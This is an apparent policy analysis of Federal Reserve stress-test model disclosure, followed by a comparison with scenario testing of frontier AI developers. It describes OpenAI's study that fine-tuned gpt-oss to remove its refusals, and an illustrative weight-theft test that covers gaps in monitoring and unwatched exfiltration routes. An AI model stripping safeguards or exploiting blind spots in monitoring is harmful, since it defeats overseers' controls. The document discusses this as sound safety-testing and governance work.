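In most of the American tests that economists have studied, banks knew the Federal Reserve's scenario but not the equations used to calculate their losses. The Fed kept its models secret so that banks could not adjust their business to suit them. Since 2020, however, the models have also determined how much capital each bank must legally hold, and companies can normally read binding rules and object to them before they take effect. Publishing the models lets banks challenge mistakes in the loss calculations, but it also lets them exploit those mistakes.

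### What banks already knew

The models were never completely secret. From 2019 the Fed published lists of key variables, loss rates for certain kinds of loans, and projected losses on portfolios of made-up loans. In 2017 it had explained why it would not publish more, and the Bank Policy Institute (2024) quotes its reasons in a legal complaint against the Fed. The Fed said banks might change their business to improve their results without reducing their risk. They might all buy similar assets, so that one shock would hurt them together. They might also copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, and miss the same dangers as the Fed.

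The results had also become predictable. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 test were almost perfectly correlated with those in the 2014 test, so a bank could guess a good deal about its next result from its last one. Their requirements could still jump from year to year, as the banks complain. If every bank's projected losses rose by half, the correlation would remain perfect, but the requirements would change a lot.

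### Hedges that would have run out

Barr describes how some banks gamed the test in the late 2010s with "macro hedges", contracts that paid out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. The contracts were short-term, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. They reduced the projected losses at some banks by billions of dollars.

Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a bank buys a three-month option that pays $100 million for every point the index falls below 60. If the index drops to 42 in the test while the option is in force, the bank receives $1.8 billion. In a real recession, the index might instead fall by 15% a quarter, to 85, 72, 61 and then 52. The first three options would expire worthless. With the index at 61, almost any further fall would make a new option pay out, so sellers would charge a great deal for it, and the bank would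 have to pay that price or go without protection.

Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The episode shows that banks will game the test when they benefit from it, but also that secrecy didn't stop them. They only needed to know that the scenario would be a severe recession, which the Fed had made public.

### When secrecy helps

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, by Leitner and Williams, analyzes mathematically whether a regulator should reveal its model. Banks game the model if the regulator reveals it, but if the regulator keeps it secret, fear of failing the test may keep banks from making investments that would benefit society.

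A simplified example shows both effects. Suppose a bank would earn 1 from a portfolio of sound loans and 2 from a portfolio of risky ones, but society would be better off with only the sound loans. The regulator's model passes 80% of sound portfolios and 20% of risky ones. The bank knows which of its loans are risky, but it can't tell which portfolios will pass unless the regulator publishes the model.

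| | Secret model, failing costs the bank 4 | Secret model, failing costs the bank 6 | Published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound portfolios the bank invests in | All | None | 80% |
| Risky portfolios the bank invests in | None | None | 20% |

If failing costs 4, the bank expects to gain 1 − 0.2 × 4, or 0.2, from a sound portfolio and to lose 1.2 on a risky one, so keeping the model secret leads it to choose only the sound portfolio. If failing costs 6, the bank expects to lose 0.2 even on a sound portfolio, so it makes no loans. If the model is published, the bank makes whatever loans will pass the test, including some bad ones.

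The regulator could get the bank to lend more by making the secret test easier. If 90% of sound portfolios and 30% of risky ones passed, a bank that loses 6 by failing would make all the sound loans and still avoid the risky ones. Leitner and Williams also find that an easier test can solve this problem, but that some disclosure may still be best, for instance when banks have a high appetite for risk. If risky portfolios in the example earned 5 instead of 2, the bank would invest in all of them when the model is secret, whether failing cost 4 or 6. Publishing the model would limit it to the 20% that pass.

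In an earlier version of their paper, Leitner and Williams (2017) found that secrecy is also a poor choice when the regulator is uncertain enough about banks' characteristics. For example, if one bank would lose 2 by failing the test and another would lose 6, a pass mark strict enough to deter the first from making risky loans may stop the second from lending at all.

The example keeps the model's accuracy fixed, but much of the American dispute is about whether publishing the model would change its accuracy. Banks expect outside experts to find errors in it, which would raise the 80% and lower the 20%. Critics expect banks to learn to design risky portfolios that pass, which would raise the 20%.

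### Publishing the results

Publishing each bank's result raises a different problem. Goldstein and Leitner show in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* that disclosure can stop banks from sharing risk with each other, although some disclosure may be necessary for them to share risk at all.

Suppose four banks each need to raise 100 by selling an asset. Two of the assets are worth 120 and two are worth 80, but buyers can't tell which is which, so they pay the average of 100 for each and all four banks survive. If the regulator publishes the values, the two banks with assets worth 80 can't raise enough and fail.

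In a crisis, only one asset might be worth 120 and the other three 80. The average is now 90, so without disclosure no bank can raise 100. Full disclosure saves only the strong bank. But if the regulator announces the same passing result for the strong bank and one weak bank, their assets are worth 100 on average and both survive. In an earlier version, Goldstein and Leitner concluded that a regulator should disclose nothing in normal times and only part of what it knows in bad times.

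A pass list like this works only while investors trust the average bank on it. They had less reason to after the European tests of 2010 and 2011 passed banks that soon failed. If the government promises public capital, as it did in 2009, regulators can identify a weak bank without leaving it to fail.

Goldstein and Haresh Sapra have pointed out another drawback of disclosure. Investors who rely on published results have less reason to do their own research, so regulators learn less from market prices. But Barr would still publish each bank's results, so the American dispute is about whether to publish the models and scenarios.

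### From the lawsuit to the new rules

On December 23, 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios. The Bank Policy Institute and four other business groups sued the Fed the next day in a federal court in Ohio. They welcomed the announcement but said they would soon lose the right to challenge some existing rules and could not be sure the Fed would act before then.

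The groups mainly argued that the models and scenarios have the force of law because they set capital requirements. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must usually publish such rules in draft and respond to significant comments. The groups also argued that the government can't hold a bank to a secret standard, and that the Fed had not properly considered requests for more openness when it wrote its policies in 2019 and 2020. They did not oppose stress tests or the stress capital buffer.

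In March 2025 the groups asked the court to decide the case without a trial, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve*. In May the court paused the case at both sides' request while the Fed prepared new rules, so the judge never decided whether secret models were legal.

The Fed published its proposals in October 2025 after a 6–1 vote, with Barr dissenting, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) reported. Michelle Bowman, by then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the changes but was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. On September 30, 2026, the Fed adopted the final rules by the same margin, and Barr dissented again. *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports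 that the business groups decided in early December to withdraw the suit.

### What the Federal Reserve must publish

鲍 reports that the final rules require the Fed to ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. The table gives the main terms of the proposals, which the final rules largely kept.

| | Before | As proposed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Partial descriptions and sample loss rates | Full documentation every year, with equations, variables, assumptions and reasons |
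| Changes to models | No public comment | Public comment on any material change before the Fed uses it |
| Scenarios | Final version by February 15, with no public comment | A draft for public comment every year, then a final version |
| Date of the balance sheets tested | December 31 | September 30 |

As an example of the yearly timetable, the Fed published the draft scenario for the 2026 test in October 2025, the final scenario on February 4 and the results on June 24.

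The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed the earlier balance sheet date to make time for comments, but the change would also make gaming harder. In the 2026 test, banks saw the draft scenario about two months before the balance sheet date, so they had time to adjust their balance sheets. With a September 30 date and an October draft, they would see that year's scenario too late to do so. However, they would still know the models and the guides for writing scenarios all year.

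The Fed has already put its new model of noninterest income out for 60 days of public comment. 中财网 reports that the business groups want the model to reflect more accurately how this income is linked to costs, for example in credit card rewards and investment banking.

### The case for publishing

The banks' best argument is about fairness. Losses from fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and similar events made up 22% of all projected losses in the 2024 test. The Fed published only the total for all banks, and the Bank Policy Institute complains that it didn't even tell each bank its own figure. A bank can ask the Fed to reconsider its result, as Morgan Stanley successfully did in 2025, but it can't easily dispute a number without seeing it or the method behind it.

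The banks also expect publication to improve the models. They argue that if a bank can improve its result without becoming safer, the model has a flaw, and publishing the model lets more people find it. The Fed acknowledged in 2017 that comments from academics and others could improve the models. Supervisors can also act directly against gaming, as they did with the macro hedges.

Publication should also make planning easier. A bank considering adding $10 billion of car loans can use the published equations to estimate how much more capital it will need. Without them, it has to guess, and may keep extra capital in case the result is worse than expected. The banks say this extra capital reduces lending and protects nobody. Hintze (2026) reports that Bowman expects the changes to make the test fairer and more effective and to strengthen market discipline. Investors who disagree with a model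 will be able to see how it treats each kind of loan.

### The case against

Barr replies that banks already had a lot of information, and he compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". He also expects banks to hold less extra capital once they can predict their results. The banks expect this too, but they and Barr disagree about whether that capital was wasted or was useful protection against losses the test had missed.

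To illustrate his warning about crowding, suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a severe recession, but the model projects 6% for one and only 3% for the other. A bank that moves $10 billion from the first kind to the second lowers its projected losses by $300 million and might need about that much less capital, but it is no safer. If ten banks do the same, together they have up to $3 billion less capital and $100 billion more of the same loans. While the model was secret, banks had to guess which loans' losses it underestimated, so they were less likely to choose the same loans.

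Comments might not correct such an error, because the banks that benefit from it have no reason to report it. Barr calls this a "one-way ratchet". Suppose a model has five errors that each raise capital requirements by 0.2 percentage points and five that each lower them by the same amount, so the errors cancel out. Banks will find and report the first five. The Fed would be right to fix each of them, but the fixes together would leave requirements one percentage point too low.

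People outside the banks can also comment, but they have less money at stake and less detailed data. The draft 2026 scenario attracted only five comments in all. *Lawsuit accuses Bowman, Fed of 'rigging' comment process* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, sued the Fed in September 2026. The group claims that Bowman coached bankers in secret meetings on how to comment on proposed capital rules. That claim is unproven and doesn't concern the stress test rules.

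Barr also worries that the models will become outdated, as the published model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. The Fed's procedure is more flexible than the one for that model, because the Fed would have to invite comments on a material change but would not have to amend a regulation. The proposal did ask whether the Fed should write the models into its regulations, which would have removed much of that advantage. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, argued that the tests were already stagnating, because the Fed had frozen banks' buffers while it considered comments. The freeze is a real drawback, but the Fed was seeking comment on all its models at once, and a later change to one model should take less time.

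Barr's proposal to separate the test from capital requirements would avoid the problem. If the two stay linked, the banks' argument about fairness is hard to answer, and the Fed has to find other ways to limit gaming. It could, for example, refuse to count short-term hedges that a bank could not afford to renew.

### What would show who is right

Banks' balance sheets are the first place to look for signs of gaming. If Barr is right, tested banks will move towards assets whose published loss rates look low compared with market prices or other lenders' estimates. Comparing them with untested banks would help, since an asset may become popular for reasons unrelated to the test.

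Researchers can also count how many model changes raise requirements and how many lower them. The early signs fit Barr's prediction, since comments on the 2026 scenario led the Fed to soften the oil price and mortgage securities shocks. But at least one of those changes corrected a plausible error, so lower requirements alone don't prove the test has become worse. A better check is to rerun the published models with actual economic conditions, as Frame and colleagues did, and see whether the errors shrink. Outsiders can do this far more easily now that the equations are public.

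If the Fed finds that a model badly underestimates a growing risk and fixes it in time for the next test, the comparison with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will look much weaker, but if the fix takes several years, Barr's fear will have come true.

The small fall in capital projected in the 2026 test would be poor evidence for critics to cite, because the Fed was still using mostly its 2025 models. Banks announced record payouts to shareholders after that test, according to 鲍, but high profits could explain those.

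A real recession would provide the best evidence of whether banks are gaming the test. Every model will be wrong about some loans, but if banks are not gaming the test, they should be no more likely to have added loans whose losses the model underestimated than other loans. If the largest unexpected losses come from assets that tested banks bought heavily after the Fed published its models, the critics will have been right about gaming.

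## Scenario tests in current AI rules and proposals

No regulator yet writes a severe scenario for AI developers and bases their requirements on the results, as the Federal Reserve does for large banks. The closest legal duty is in the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers who follow it write their own scenarios, test their models and leave a safety margin.

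### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act is binding, but signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company that does not sign must show in another way that it obeys the law, and can expect more requests for information.

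In the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask each developer to consider at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

A developer assessing the risk of cyberattacks might write a scenario in which a criminal group uses its model to shut down hospital computers. The developer then traces how the model could contribute, for instance by finding weak points in the hospitals' software. The code calls this step risk modelling. Next, the developer tests whether the model can do those things. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the criminals would be.

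The choice of scenario therefore affects how demanding the test is. A scenario about amateurs requires less skill from testers than one about professionals, and the developer decides which to write. The code calls for "appropriate" scenarios but does not supply any or specify their severity.

Under the code, the developer also estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and may use words such as "unlikely" and "high". A low estimated probability can help justify accepting the risk of a disastrous scenario, whereas a bank stress test assumes that the recession happens.

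To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and says what safeguards each tier calls for. It must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the test, the test may have missed some of its abilities, and the safeguards may fail. The code does not say how large the margin should be. Suppose a tier starts at a 60% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and a new model scores 50%. If users of earlier models raised such scores by 15 points with better tools, the developer should treat the new model as having reached the tier, but a developer that allowed for only 5 points would not do so.

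Before release, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, how large the margin is and what could make that reasoning fail. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A developer that searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any may go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

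### What happens when a developer falls short

If a developer finds that a model's risks are unacceptable, the code requires it to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This requirement relies on the developer to report a bad result against its own interests.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with developers and use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

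No formula links a test result to a penalty, so much depends on whether the AI Office can spot a weak assessment. In a 2025 statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's drafters called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. In May 2026, Christoph still described the unit as small and said qualified outside evaluators were even scarcer. The Office might therefore do little to challenge a developer that chose a mild scenario and a thin margin.

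### Capability thresholds and a worst-case study

The code's tiers resemble the capability thresholds that OpenAI and other developers had already adopted voluntarily. A threshold describes an ability that would make serious harm much easier, and the developer commits to stronger safeguards once a model has it. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

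Developers can't test that directly, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, and compare the model's results with those of human experts and earlier models. A poor score is usually more informative than a good one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that a model that does badly on hacking exercises probably lacks skills it would need for a real attack, but a model that does well might still be unable to carry out an attack.

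Reaching a threshold does not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and released it with extra safeguards. This approach works less well for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can run a copy, remove its safeguards and keep it for good.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues at the company assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model as such an attacker might, first to stop refusing harmful requests, which cut refusals to almost zero, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

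The altered model still did worse overall than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. In biology it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point. On further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

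The study was a better test than checking whether the released model refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker would remove the refusals. Its comparison with other open models probably overstated gpt-oss's relative risk, since the researchers did not give those models the same extra training.

The weakest part is the assumption about the attacker. Attackers get better tools and bigger budgets, and a published model can't be recalled, so a scenario that was severe in 2025 becomes milder every year. The conclusion also relied on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly. Apart from the tests with SecureBio, OpenAI chose the scenario, ran the tests and made the decision itself.

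### Voluntary review in the United States

California has a frontier AI safety law in force, but Congress has not passed one. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to models before release, though in practice they may have little choice. Claims Journal reported that export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily that month, and that OpenAI significantly changed another model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime.

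*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors can check a developer's work, but someone would still have to decide what to test for if every company were to face the same scenario.

### Who would write and run the tests under the 2026 proposals

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published on June 2, 2026. Anthropic (2026) published its own framework eight days later. In July the Treasury and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put forward similar plans for an industry watchdog. By early December, Congress had three major proposals before it.

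| | Who writes the tests or scenarios | Who runs the tests | What a failure could trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | A federal center, working with developers | The federal center, before release | The center could not block the release |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, for four listed risks | The developer, with an outside evaluator | Fines, a ban on new releases, or limits on existing models |
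| Hassabis's watchdog | The watchdog, with agencies and national laboratories | Independent experts at the watchdog | Not settled in July |
| The three proposals in Congress | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Varies between the proposals | The government could block the model |

OpenAI's blueprint would make evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation compulsory. The center already evaluates some models under voluntary agreements. If it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's capacity to keep up. There are also no agreed ways to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development, so the center would first have to invent part of the test.

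Anthropic's framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would assess the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and publish a report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the full report and the most capable models, then publish its own view. The government could assign evaluators at random so that companies couldn't choose lenient ones.

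Anthropic offers several options for enforcement without recommending one. In one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding of significant risk by the developer or its evaluator, and not on its own assessment of risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but if the agency noticed a dangerous scenario that the developer and the evaluator had missed, it would have no power to stop the release.

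The watchdog plans are modeled on Finra, which regulates US brokerage firms with money from the industry and authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hassabis wants AI companies to fund the body so that it can afford expert staff and computing power. The Treasury's version would also let technology companies and Wall Street firms help set the standards. When Claims Journal reported on it, the administration had not decided which assessments to require or how to pay for them.

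Giving companies a role in setting the standards was already controversial. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also wanted independent audits to be compulsory.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed first weaker and then stricter rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than one of the bills already in Congress and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are under existing law. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It combines compulsory risk assessments with outside testing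 and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases, which matters because a company can use a powerful model internally before releasing it. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The three proposals in Congress differ mainly in how much they would require:

- The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the administration already does.
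- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

All three would let officials block a dangerous model, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. That decision would serve much the same purpose as setting the scenario's severity and the pass mark in a bank test. An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), made "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" the first term it defined.

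### Testing banks against AI

"AI stress test" can also mean testing how banks and other financial firms would cope with a shock caused by AI. Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* reports that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for such tests in January 2026. More than three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI, and the committee warned that regulators' wait-and-see approach could lead to serious harm. It also wanted closer oversight of the cloud companies that many firms depend on.

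AI trading systems may all react the same way, for example by selling bonds whenever prices fall by 3%. Like the conflicting plans in the Bank of England's system-wide exercise, this problem would not show up in a test of one firm alone.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat consumers, first said only that they would consider the recommendations carefully. The Treasury appointed two "AI Champions" from the banking industry to promote safe adoption. Later in 2026, QA Financial reported that the Bank was using scenario analysis and simulations to study how AI trading agents might herd together. The Financial Conduct Authority was letting firms test AI services in real conditions under its supervision. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank some credit but criticized the Treasury for still not using its powers over cloud and technology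 providers.

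## Whether a supervisory stress test could work for AI developers

The tests that Hillier's committee called for would add AI to the shocks that banks are tested against, so regulators could run them with existing methods. To test AI developers, regulators would need to replace each part of the bank test.

| Part of the test | For a bank | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A severe recession | A specific attack, misuse or accident |
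| Data on exposure | Records of each loan | Records of who can reach a model and which safeguards are running |
| Model | Equations that turn the scenario into losses | Practice attacks and expert judgment |
| Yardstick | The CET1 ratio | No common measure |
| Consequence | Limits on payouts to shareholders | A repair deadline, or limits on training or release |
| Backstop | Public capital | Government help with security, but nothing that reverses the harm |

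A regulator could fairly easily write a scenario, such as a government trying to steal a model, and give the same one to every developer. At present, each developer chooses which attackers to prepare for and can change its mind. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its safety policy so that its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and the new wording may have fairly described what its defenses could stop. But under a supervisory stress test, a developer could not exclude an attacker because its defenses were weak, just as a bank cannot exclude falling house prices because it has too many mortgages.

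Supervisors would find it harder to get good data from AI developers than from banks. Banks report their loans in a standard format, while developers have no common way to record who can access a model. Developers can also be wrong about their own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters were off for those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A supervisor who relied on the company's list of safeguards then would have counted the filters as working.

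Nobody has equations for estimating the harm from an AI scenario like those the Federal Reserve uses to estimate bank losses. Developers combine test results with argument, and outsiders often dispute the argument. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned Anthropic's use of a survey in its assessment of automated AI research. METR also thought the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

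The lack of a common unit for AI harms is a deeper problem. Credit card losses and trading losses reduce the same capital, so the Federal Reserve can add them together. A regulator has no similar way to add a model's contribution to biological attacks to its contribution to cyberattacks. It would need a separate test and pass mark for each kind of harm, and developers have few measurable pass marks to offer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic 10% for its security thresholds because the company had only vaguely estimated the resources it should devote to containment.

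### An example: a state steals a model's weights

Theft of a model's weights would suit a first test because testers can measure much of what happens and because the stakes are high. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted copy.

A regulator could set the test's severity with the five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarizes the levels.

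| Security level | What a developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at once |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

The test below is only an illustration, and all its figures are invented. A foreign intelligence service has six months to prepare and wants a complete copy of a developer's best model. It can steal passwords, recruit an employee or break into a supplier. The developer would need level 4 security to stop it reliably. Government testers play the attacker and try to copy a dummy file the same size as the weights, so that nothing valuable leaves the company. They then calculate

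share copied = copying speed × (time to detect + time to cut off) / size of the file

Suppose the file is 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes. A thief sending out 1,000 megabytes a second needs 17 minutes to copy it. At 10 megabytes a second the theft takes 28 hours, and at 0.1 megabytes a second it takes almost four months. Slowing the thief down gives the developer more time to notice. The scheme in *Verifying LLM Inference* is meant to lengthen an undetected theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

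The pass mark has two parts:

- On every route that the testers try, the developer must stop the copying before 20% of the file has left.
- The developer must monitor at least 95% of its access points, meaning the accounts, servers and backups from which someone could read the weights.

| Route | Copying speed, in megabytes a second | Time to copy everything | Time to detect and cut off | Share copied |
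|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen staff account | 100 | 2.8 hours | 25 minutes | 15% |
| Supplier's software | 10 | 28 hours | 4 hours | 14% |
| Backup store | 20 | 14 hours | Never detected | 100% |

The developer lists 60 access points and monitors 57 of them, which is exactly 95%. But the testers find four more that it had forgotten and does not monitor, including the backup store. It actually monitors 57 of 64, or 89%, so it fails both parts of the test. Its list was wrong in the same way as Bankia's loan records, and no one could have found the error by calculating from the list.

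The share copied matters more than coverage, because even a developer with 95% coverage leaves some access points open, and an intelligence service with six months to prepare would look for them. To improve its result, the developer could respond faster or limit how fast data can leave. Halving either the response time or the copying speed would cut the loss through the staff account to 7.5%. Neither change would stop someone from walking out with a disk, so a full test would also have to include physical routes. There are 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. Testers could try a sample of them without announcing which ones.

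The consequences could grow with the shortfall, as the payout limits on banks do. A developer that lost between 20% and 50% of the file might get 60 days to fix the problem and take the test again. One that lost more might also have to disconnect its best model from outside networks until it passed.

Today's leading developers would probably fail. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own August risk report had described state attackers using novel techniques as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said no frontier developer met that standard.

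A failure would therefore surprise few people, but the details could still be useful. In 2009 investors already had a good idea which banks were weak, but the test showed them how large the shortfalls were. A security test could show which routes are worst and how much faster a developer needs to respond.

Outside evaluators might be unable to run a harder scenario. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 attackers as having expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art", so only another intelligence service could imitate them well.

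### A backstop for security

Microsoft asked experts in eight fields what AI could learn from how those fields test for risk. In the case study on banks in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Judge argues that US regulators were willing to run a rigorous test in 2009 because Congress had given the Treasury $700 billion that it could put into weak banks. Judge writes that regulators hesitate to run a public exercise that might reveal bad news unless they have the tools to contain the damage.

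The European tests of 2010 and 2011 fit this argument, since they had no common fund behind them and found few shortfalls. The argument applies at least as strongly to AI security. A regulator that announced that a developer did not monitor its backups would be helping thieves. It could keep the details confidential until the developer had fixed the problem, but the fix might take a long time. Banks raised most of the capital they needed within six months, while *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

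Governments could provide some of the help. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving developers more access to government vetting of staff and to government penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system with permission. IFP, a think tank, has proposed a national program to reach level 5, covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities.

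While that work was under way, the regulator's main protection would be its power to keep a model offline or stop a developer from training a stronger one. This could cost a developer far more than a suspended dividend costs a bank. Even ordinary improvements, such as isolating systems and restricting employees' access, could slow the development of new models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). A regulator whose only response to a failed test was to halt a company's main business might be tempted to set an easy test.

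Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* groups bank stress tests with cybersecurity tests, saying both may mainly provide information about risk instead of triggering enforcement. This describes exploratory scenarios well, but the main US test sets a binding capital requirement by formula. Microsoft develops AI and would benefit from a test with no penalties.

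### Who should run the test

Whoever runs the test must be able to report bad results about powerful companies. The Federal Reserve does not need Congress to approve its budget, and its governors serve long terms. OFHEO, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, depended on Congress for annual funding and never updated its failing model. This comparison supports using an independent supervisor, although the law also made OFHEO's model hard to change, and the Federal Reserve weakened its own rules in 2019 despite its independence. The bills in Congress would put an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, where it would have less protection from political pressure than the Federal Reserve.

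Private auditors could start sooner, but they could have the same conflicts of interest as the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them. A few large banks provided much of the business, and the agencies helped them design securities that would earn high ratings. Many of those securities later suffered heavy losses. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, so an auditor that upset one could lose a large part of its income. An auditor might also advise a developer on how to pass and then grade the result. The government could at least keep developers from choosing the most lenient auditor by assigning auditors at random.

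Letting developers certify themselves would be even riskier. Mitch and colleagues studied seven US programs that set security standards for industries such as nuclear power and health care. The US health department at first relied mainly on organizations' own assessments of how well they protected patients' data. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defense contractors also vouched for their own security, until audits in 2019 found that some did not use multifactor authentication.

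Outside checks work only if they have enough staff. The number of health data investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60, while complaints and incidents rose. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which kind of program produced the best security, because there was too little public data on how well the companies were protected. A common test would provide some of that data.

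### Harm that capital cannot absorb

A bank's capital absorbs losses before they reach its depositors, but AI developers have no similar buffer to protect the people a stolen model could harm. Mitch and colleagues point out that a company may have too little reason to invest in security when a breach would hurt outsiders more than the company. Requiring developers to have more equity could help pay compensation, but it would not prevent an attack or recover a stolen model.

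This is a good reason not to copy the capital requirement, but regulators could still require spare capacity before a crisis. For a developer, that would mostly be time and control, such as enough warning to cut off a thief or shut down a misbehaving model.

A regulator could also test what happens after a model is stolen. If the stolen model is good at finding flaws in widely used software, the test could measure how long the developer takes to warn the software's makers and how long the makers take to fix the flaws. A quick response would reduce the harm, but some harm might be irreversible, so the pass mark should give more weight to prevention.

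### Testing without a history of losses

The Federal Reserve can estimate credit card losses from the records of millions of borrowers. There is no comparable record of model weight theft. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, no case had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025.

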